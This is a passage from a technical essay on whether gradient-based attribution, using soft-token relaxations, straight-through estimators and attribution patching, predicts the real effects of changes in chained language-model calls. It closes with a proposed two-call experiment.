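The last column uses Gumbel-softmax mixtures at a temperature of 0.5. The noise changes which token has the largest weight, and that token is always the one Gumbel-max would have sampled. If the model responds mainly to the token with the largest weight, its reasoning is again close to what it would be with ordinary sampling.

In the expense example without noise, the mixture is 60% yes in every run, so a call B that followed the largest weight would approve about 90% of claims. With noise, yes has the largest weight in 60% of runs, no in 30% and maybe in 10%, which brings the approval rate back to about 65%.

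Noise from a Dirichlet distribution, which draws random sets of weights, raised the averages to 78.36, 81.39 and 83.12, close to the scores for sampling. Wu and colleagues explain that Dirichlet weights tend either to fall almost entirely on one token or to stay close to the original mixture, whereas Gumbel noise can keep the weights both random and soft. Gumbel mixtures beat sampling by 1.0 to 1.6 points, so the smaller weights may carry some useful information. But the researchers tried seven temperatures before settling on 0.5, and that choice may account for part of this small gain.

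*Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (2025) also found that feeding a model the plain weighted mixture lowered performance in most cases. Its method samples a token as usual and gives that token extra weight in the mixture, which likewise restores the random choice.

### Tests on other models

Some earlier evidence was more favourable to averaging. In *Superposed Decoding*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2024) fed Llama-2-7B a mixture of the latest tokens from three drafts and compared its output with the weighted sum of its outputs for the separate tokens. The cosine similarity stayed at or above 0.6 for the first ten steps, and they called the model "sufficiently linear" over that range. The approximation was good enough to produce several short autocomplete suggestions at once, with help from word-frequency statistics. But a cosine of 0.6 means an angle of 53 degrees, far too large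 an error for attribution.

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* that models can treat an embedding between two tokens as having a meaning distinct from either token's. A mixture of two tokens might therefore produce a response that neither token would produce, which is a different failure from ignoring the token with less weight.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, repeated the comparison between soft and hard tokens with QwQ-32B. At every fiftieth step of Soft Thinking, they replaced the soft token with its most likely component and compared the internal states. The average cosine similarity was 0.996. This sounds like strong support for Wu and colleagues, but the soft tokens had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats, about the same as a two-token mixture with weights of 95.6% and 4.4%.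 A model that averaged perfectly would also have changed very little. (The message in the expense example has an entropy of 0.90 nats.)

Their experiment with Pythia-1B, a smaller open model, avoids this problem. They mixed randomly chosen tokens in equal proportions, so that none dominated, and used the logit lens at each layer. The uncertainty of the prediction dropped sharply in the final layers however many tokens they mixed, but stayed high in a copy of the network with random weights. Checkpoints from Pythia's training show the drop developing gradually, which suggests that the model learned it by predicting single next tokens. The result doesn't show which token, if any, determined the final prediction.

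A model could also treat a soft token in ways other than averaging or following the strongest token. Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in several blanks at once and had not been trained on soft tokens. For 70 short prompts with two to four blanks, they ran each model on every combination of real inputs and computed two exact predictions to compare with the model's soft-token prediction. The *additive* prediction averages the probabilities. The *multiplicative* prediction averages their logarithms and rescales, so an output becomes unlikely if any heavily weighted input makes it very unlikely.

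| Model | Distance from additive prediction | Distance from multiplicative prediction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0.210 | 0.041 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.050 | 0.002 |
| LLaDA-2.0 mini | 0.220 | 0.084 |
| Dream | 0.057 | 0.012 |

The multiplicative prediction was closer for all four models. An additive mixture of "New York" and "San Diego" would include combinations such as "New Diego". The multiplicative rule can help avoid these because each word makes the wrong partner unlikely.

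These soft tokens also contain part of the embedding that marks a blank, and Kawamura and colleagues adjusted the tokens' lengths to suit the models. The numbers may not apply to a model that generates text from left to right. Still, this is the most direct test of the averaging condition, and the condition failed in all four models.

### Models trained to use continuous inputs

The strongest evidence for parallel reasoning comes from models trained to do it. Gozeten and colleagues trained small transformers on a puzzle in which the model puts a plus or minus sign in front of each number to get the smallest total that isn't negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the answer is 1, because −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. After one number, the possible totals are 2 and −2, and after two they are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The training target at each intermediate step was an equal mixture of all the totals possible at that point.

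With four numbers and embeddings of 32 dimensions, this model solved 98.9% of the puzzles, compared with 84.9% for a model trained to write one total at a time. With only 16 dimensions, both solved around 55%, because the larger set of totals no longer fitted into the embedding. A mixture can therefore represent several paths if the model has learned to use it and the embedding has enough dimensions.

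Adapting an existing model is less reliable. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues studied Coconut, a method that trains a model to take its last internal state as the next input, using puzzles that require following a chain of statements about invented categories. When they fine-tuned four pretrained models, removing the continuous steps lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, and the models had already found the answer before those steps began.

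In a two-layer model trained from scratch, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without the continuous steps. At intermediate steps, the model gave most weight to the correct next category but kept substantial weight on other reachable ones. The experiment shows that a network can learn to carry alternatives, but it doesn't test soft tokens directly, because Coconut's inputs are internal states rather than mixtures of token embeddings.

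Larger models have also been trained on soft inputs. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models this way on mathematics problems, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe their accuracy as comparable to that of ordinary reasoning. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the models track several paths. Giving a model more paths to learn from may not help. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which Coconut and a related method gained nothing from additional valid solutions to the same problem.

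For attribution, how call B's model was trained matters most. A model trained on mixtures of tokens may respond to them roughly as the averaging condition requires. Most deployed models were trained only on whole tokens, and retraining one to handle mixtures would change the model the analyst wanted to study.

### Soft and hard choices in logic-gate networks

Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, tested what happens when training uses mixtures but the finished system makes hard choices. In Kim's logic-gate networks, each node has 16 possible operations, such as AND or XOR, and the finished network uses the one with the largest logit.

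Kim tested networks whose forward pass used either a mixture of operations or a single one, each with and without Gumbel noise. Kim measured the selection gap as the network's accuracy with its training-time forward pass minus its accuracy when every node uses its top operation. The table shows results for six-layer networks on black-and-white images of handwritten digits, at a temperature of 2.

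| Forward pass | Largest gap, no noise | Largest gap, Gumbel noise | Final gap, no noise | Final gap, Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 24% | 40% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Hard choice | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 0.0% |

The networks trained on mixtures could lower their loss by blending operations that did not work well alone. Gumbel noise made this worse, which contradicts an earlier explanation that the noise itself closes the gap. The gap was largest during training and had mostly disappeared by the end. At a temperature of 0.5, the largest gap for mixtures without noise was only 0.1%.

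The noisy straight-through method, which makes a hard choice in the forward pass and uses Gumbel-softmax in the backward pass, had a different weakness. Its accuracy fell from about 98% to about 50% when the temperature dropped to 0.05. At that temperature, nearly all the gradient goes to whichever operation the noise selected, so training can reinforce a poor early choice. Kim prevented the collapse by keeping the temperature high in the backward pass until the nodes' probabilities clearly favored particular operations.

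The percentages don't transfer to language models. Kim's gaps arose because the networks learned to exploit mixtures, and a pretrained language model that was never trained on mixtures can't have learned to depend on them. Its responses to mixtures may still be wrong because they are unfamiliar. The collapse is also a training failure, so it doesn't arise when an analyst only computes gradients.

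The principle that the forward pass should match the real system also applies to language models, but there it favours a different method. Kim's finished networks always take the top option, so the method without noise has no gap. Most language models sample, so the noisy straight-through method reproduces their real forward pass exactly, while the method without noise reproduces greedy decoding. In the expense example, greedy decoding would approve 90% of claims instead of 65%.

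### A real forward pass and an artificial backward pass

With a straight-through estimator, call B computes the same numbers in the forward pass as it does in the running system. Kim points out that a hard forward pass also makes the backward pass start from the slope of the loss at the network's actual output, so only the rest of the gradient comes from the smooth mixture. For two chained calls, this is the slope at the embedding that call B received. But that slope still depends on call B's response to inputs that no text can produce, which is why $f_1$ and $f_2$ gave different straight-through estimates.

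Wu and colleagues' finding suggests how badly this could go wrong. One can imitate a model that follows the largest weight by raising each weight to the tenth power, rescaling the results to add up to 1, and averaging call B's approval probabilities using the new weights. A mixture of 60% yes and 40% no becomes 98.3% yes and 1.7% no. This doesn't affect real tokens, because their weights of 0 and 1 stay the same.

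With this rule, mixing a small amount of another token into a pure one has no effect at first, because the tenth power of a very small number is negligible. The slope at every real token is zero, so the straight-through estimate is zero in every run. The table compares this rule with averaging the probabilities and averaging the log-odds. The exact gradient for the logit of yes is 0.15 under all three rules.

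| How call B combines tokens | Approval probability for the soft message | Gradient through the soft message | Average straight-through gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the probabilities | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Averages the log-odds | 0.711 | 0.159 | 0.099 |
| Follows the largest weight | 0.899 | 0.007 | 0 |

ReinMax, a more accurate variant of straight-through, would also give zero for the last rule because it uses only slopes at real tokens. Slopes in actual language models can't all be zero, since GRADE trained one successfully with straight-through gradients. But the slope for a token that would change call B's decision could still be much too small.

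Adding Gumbel noise to the soft message helps with the last rule. Raising the weights to the tenth power is equivalent to dividing the temperature by ten, so mixtures at a temperature of 0.5 behave like averaged ones at 0.05. The average gradient is then close to 0.15, but the estimates vary so much at this temperature that reaching a standard error of 0.015 takes about 1,350 runs. The score-function estimator needs 183 runs and doesn't depend on how the model treats mixtures.

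The straight-through forward pass is exact under all three rules, because the rules give the same result for every message that call A can send. So a selection gap of zero is not evidence that the gradients are accurate.

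## Whether a gradient predicts the effect of a real change

Even an exact gradient measures only the effect of a very small change to a number. Most questions about a chain of calls concern larger changes, such as switching off an attention head or sending "no" instead of "yes", which can alter everything that follows. Interpretability researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some find that gradient scores almost match the effects of disabling components one at a time, while others expect gradients to miss parts of the network that work most reliably. Most of the evidence comes from single calls, where the gradient and the effect of a real change are both easy to measure.

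### Gradients and patching within one call

The usual comparison uses two matched inputs, such as two expense claims that differ in one word. *Activation patching* runs the model on one claim, replaces one component's output with its output on the other claim, and measures the change in a score $M$, such as a token's log-probability. If the component's output changes from $a$ to $a + \delta$, the effect is $M(a + \delta) - M(a)$. *Attribution patching* estimates this effect as $\nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$, the gradient times the change.

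The gradient estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components, whereas activation patching takes a new run for each. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in a model with 70 billion parameters. They found that gradients located the most important components better than any other fast method they tried. They recommended using gradients to rank the components, then running activation patching on the top-ranked ones.

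Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error of gradient scores for the five components with the largest real effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of real effects. They also tried two improvements. One adds the second-order term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives, and recalculates it at five points between $a$ and $a + \delta$. The other, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over ten points along the same path.

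| Model and task | Plain gradient | Second-order correction | Average along the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2, comparing numbers | 44.1% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.7% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

With enough points, the average along the path should give the exact effect. On the factual tasks, the two improved methods agree to within about half a percentage point, which suggests they have nearly converged. Both are still far from the patching result, so some of that error may come from a mismatch between the path and the patched run instead of from curvature. On the other tasks, the plain gradient's error ranged from 7% to 44%.

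Errors of this size can change which components look important. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by patching but 27th by gradient, because the gradient underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error came from the network after the component. The curvature of that whole path was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. An analyst therefore can't judge a gradient's reliability from the component alone. In a relaxed surrogate of two chained calls, the path also includes the soft message and all of call B, which can add further error.

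Other comparisons also give mixed results. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) recommends gradient scores for finding circuits, but its scores explained only 27% of the variance in patching effects and were about twice as large as the real effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation (0.089) between gradient predictions and patching effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions. For changes involving directions, the gradient predicted the largest positive effect of any kind, but patching gave a negative effect.

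*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared gradients with patching on 100 pairs of sentences. For the layers of GPT-2 Large that process each position separately, the correlation was 0.006. It rose to 0.956 when the derivatives were replaced with modified rules that, among other changes, treat attention weights and normalisation factors as constants. These rules would give the wrong answer for a very small change, but they predicted the effect of a real replacement far better than the true derivative did.

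### Saturation, cancellation and compensation

Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which gradients miss important components. One is a saturated softmax. Suppose an attention head in call A can attend to either "receipt attached" or "thank you", with attention scores of 8 and 0. The softmax gives "receipt attached" a weight of 0.9997, and the derivative of that weight with respect to its score is 0.0003. If patching lowers the score from 8 to −8, the weight drops by 0.999, but the gradient predicts a drop of 0.005. The more strongly the head attends to the receipt, the smaller this gradient is. Kramár and colleagues correct the error by recomputing the softmax with the new score and using gradients only for the rest of the network.

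A gradient estimate can also be far off when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the final score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the real one. To find such components, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient at one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

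Patching a single component can also fail. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an attention head puts a weight of 0.5 on each of two positions that carry the same information, with value 1, and a weight of 0 on a third position with value 0. The head's output is 1. If we remove either of the first two positions, the softmax moves its weight to the other and the output stays at 1. The output changes only if we remove both. The gradient for either position's attention score is the position's weight times the difference between its value and the output, which is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. This has the same form as the exact gradient $P(k)\,(V(k) - J)$ between two calls, which would also be zero if call A chose only between "yes" and "yeah".

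Edin and colleagues argue that both positions deserve credit, just as two soldiers who fire fatal shots at the same moment are both responsible for the death. Their method, GIM, leaves the forward pass unchanged but recalculates the softmax at a temperature of 2 in the backward pass. This gives positions with little weight more influence on the gradient, so the terms no longer cancel exactly. GIM also treats normalisation factors as constants and halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities.

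On a set of yes-or-no questions, deleting the tokens that GIM ranked highest lowered the output of a one-billion-parameter Llama model by 69% on average, compared with 18% for gradient times input. But when Zhang and Wang patched one head at a time, they found GIM less accurate than plain gradients on 12 of 13 tasks. On GPT-2's name task, GIM's error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for plain gradients.

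These results are compatible because the deletion test removes many tokens together, so a duplicate can't compensate for long, while patching one head leaves its duplicates in place. GIM is designed to credit components whose effects single patching can't detect. It also changes the scale of the scores, which puts it at a disadvantage when the test measures their size. Patching is better for predicting what would happen without one component. GIM may be more useful for finding every part of call A that supplied a reason for approval, though Edin and colleagues concede they can't prove that correcting for compensation is why their temperature change helps.

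### Influence on a logit

The methods in *Jacobian Scopes* make the local character of gradient scores explicit. Liu and colleagues write $x_t$ for the embedding of an earlier token and $y$ for the final internal state from which the model calculates its logits. The Jacobian $J_t = \partial y / \partial x_t$ contains the derivatives of every entry of $y$ with respect to every entry of $x_t$. The influence of the token is

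$$\|v^\top J_t\|_2,$$

where the vector $v$ selects what to explain. To explain one token's logit, $v$ is the row of the output matrix that produces that logit. Another choice follows the direction in which the whole next-token distribution changes fastest, and a third measures the model's confidence. All three need only one backward pass.

The influence score is the largest change in a logit, per unit of distance, that a small movement of the embedding could cause. If the slopes of the logit with respect to a two-dimensional embedding are 3 and 4, the influence is 5, so moving the embedding by 0.01 in the most effective direction changes the logit by about 0.05. But replacing the word moves the embedding a fixed distance in a fixed direction. If the replacement moves it by 4 in the first dimension and −3 in the second, the predicted change is 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0, although the influence is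 still 5. The real effect may differ from this prediction because the slopes can change over that distance.

Liu and colleagues also tested the scores by deleting whole tokens. They set the most influential 5%, 10% and 20% of embeddings to zero and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct next word. For a small Llama model, on passages whose last word depends on distant context, the drop was about five times as large as when they deleted random tokens. Local slopes can therefore find the tokens that matter, even for large changes. But the test checks only how the scores rank tokens, not whether a token with twice the score has twice the effect. Liu and colleagues restrict their causal interpretation to the region near the input where the model is approximately linear.

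### Rounding errors that change the whole text

When a model writes many tokens, a small change to one logit can change every later token. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* without changing the prompt or the model. They ran greedy decoding, which should always produce the same text, under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. These settings change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors.

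A seven-billion-parameter reasoning model using BF16, a common 16-bit number format, wrote different texts under different settings for over 90% of the problems in MATH500. With 32-bit arithmetic, this happened for only 2.2% of the problems. In one case, "know" was more likely than "have" under one setting (49.75% to 43.91%), but "have" was slightly more likely under another (46.65% to 46.64%). The gap between their logits had changed by about 0.125, which is the spacing between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32.

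The outcomes varied much less than the texts did. On MATH500, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings was 1.04 percentage points. On AIME'24, a mathematics contest, it was 9.15 points, but with only 30 problems in the set, that is fewer than three problems. Total accuracy can hide individual answers that changed in opposite directions. Still, the results support the reply to the butterfly-effect objection, which is that averages can remain stable even when individual texts do not.

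Comparing a single greedy text from before and after disabling a component gives poor evidence of the component's effect, because a change in hardware settings could also make the texts differ. Replaying recorded noise has the same weakness whenever two noisy totals are almost equal. Yuan and colleagues' partial remedy is to store the model's weights in 16 bits but do every calculation in 32. This kept the share of differing texts below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference.

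### Where the text can fork

Most tokens make little difference to the final answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for exceptions in text written by GPT-3.5. At each position, they took every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from it and recorded the final answers. In one example, the model had to identify an actress. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the model began to write the name Mia Sara, after which nearly all continuations ended with the wrong answer. Other shifts occurred at less obvious tokens, such as an opening bracket.

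The share of texts with at least one such abrupt change ranged from 0% for a coin-flip puzzle to 63% for a task of joining the last letters of names. Small risks also add up over a text. On average across the tasks, the estimated chance of finishing without drawing a token that would greatly change the likely answers was only 13% to 33%.

With only thirty continuations, chance can create apparent changes. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used 200 continuations per alternative on 100 multiple-choice questions with two open models. With that many, the distribution of answers changed smoothly along most of the text and jumped sharply at a few positions. The sampling error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of continuations, so halving it takes about four times as many.

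Measuring how uncertain the model is about each token takes less compute and is another way to look for forks. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* for more than a million tokens written by Qwen3-8B on contest mathematics. About half had an entropy below 0.01, which means the choice was almost certain. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The most uncertain tokens were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", which can take an argument in a new direction.

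Uncertainty alone doesn't make a token important. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) describe low-confidence tokens as mostly filler and high-confidence ones as the core of the reasoning. In one text, they judged an early, fairly confident "Wait" to be a useful check and a late, improbable "Wait" to be a detour that wasted 700 tokens. Training based on this idea shortened an eight-billion-parameter model's responses by 76% with almost no change in accuracy. The two accounts differ less than they seem, because a token that starts a useless detour is still a fork in the reasoning. Resampling shows where the alternatives would have led, which neither entropy nor confidence can show.

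The break between calls matters mainly where more than one token is likely, as the exact gradient shows. Suppose a token has two possible values, after which call B approves 90% or 20% of claims, respectively. If their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the gradient of the expected approval rate with respect to the first value's logit is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168. If they are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.0069, about 24 times smaller. Treating a near-certain token as fixed therefore introduces little error for small changes.

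A large change can create new forks. Suppose that disabling an attention head lowers the first token's logit by 5. In the near-certain case, the token's probability drops from 0.99 to 0.40 and the approval rate drops by 41 percentage points, while the gradient predicts a drop of 3.5 points. An analyst who looked only at uncertain tokens in the original text would miss this position, because the token became uncertain only when the head was disabled.

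### Why better training does not validate attributions

Training can succeed with an approximate gradient because the optimiser gets a new one after every step and can correct earlier mistakes. An attribution describes the model at one setting, so no later step corrects its errors.

A change to the gradient can improve training without improving attribution. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen models with a policy gradient but kept only the contributions of the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with the full gradient, results were similar for the eight-billion-parameter model, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.7 percentage points higher on AIME'24 and 11.0 higher on AIME'25. The reduced gradient leaves out the other 80% of tokens, but many of them are parts of equations, where changing a digit can easily make the answer wrong.

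GRADE's high reward therefore shows that its straight-through gradients were useful for training, but it doesn't show that they divided credit correctly between components. Poor training results don't refute an attribution method either, since an analyst can average out the noise that slows training.

### A test with two calls

Existing studies cover parts of the comparison. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares integrated gradients with the effects of editing tokens in responses from two open models. In a closer analysis of ten responses, the correlation was lower when all tokens were included, probably because most had small scores that noise could easily obscure. Li and colleagues went further by comparing scores for neurons with the loss of accuracy after they disabled groups of neurons and sampled new solutions. Neither study includes a message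 passed from one call to another or a test of a relaxed surrogate.

A direct test could use the expense example with real models. Call A would write a message of about 50 tokens about a claim, and call B would approve or reject the claim. Both would run on open models with the same vocabulary. The researchers would choose 100 attention heads in call A, half of them with high surrogate scores and half at random. For every head, they would measure three things:

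- the surrogate gradient, from straight-through and from Gumbel-softmax at several temperatures, multiplied by the change in the head's output
- the score-function gradient multiplied by the same change, with enough runs to make its error small
- the change in the approval rate when the head is disabled in call A and both calls run again with real tokens

At an approval rate of 65%, about 2,275 runs per head give a standard error of one percentage point. For 100 heads, that is 227,500 runs and about 11 million tokens from call A, plus a large set of unmodified runs. This is feasible, since *Forking Fast* used 1.77 billion tokens. Using the same sampling noise in modified and unmodified runs could reduce the number of runs needed, unless rounding errors make the texts diverge first.

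The researchers would also have to decide what "disabled" means. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that gradient methods that did well when the test replaced activations with those from another input did much worse when it set them to zero. A matched input is hard to define for a message that call A is still writing, so the researchers could replace each head's output with its average, then repeat the experiment with zero. They could also disable some heads in pairs to reveal duplicates that compensate for each other. To see how much agreement sampling noise allows, they could split the reruns in half and compare the two sets of effects.

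The score-function gradient can show the source of the error. If it predicts the reruns well and the surrogate does not, the error comes from the relaxation. If the surrogate matches the score-function gradient but neither predicts the reruns, disabling a head is too large a change for a gradient at a single point to predict.
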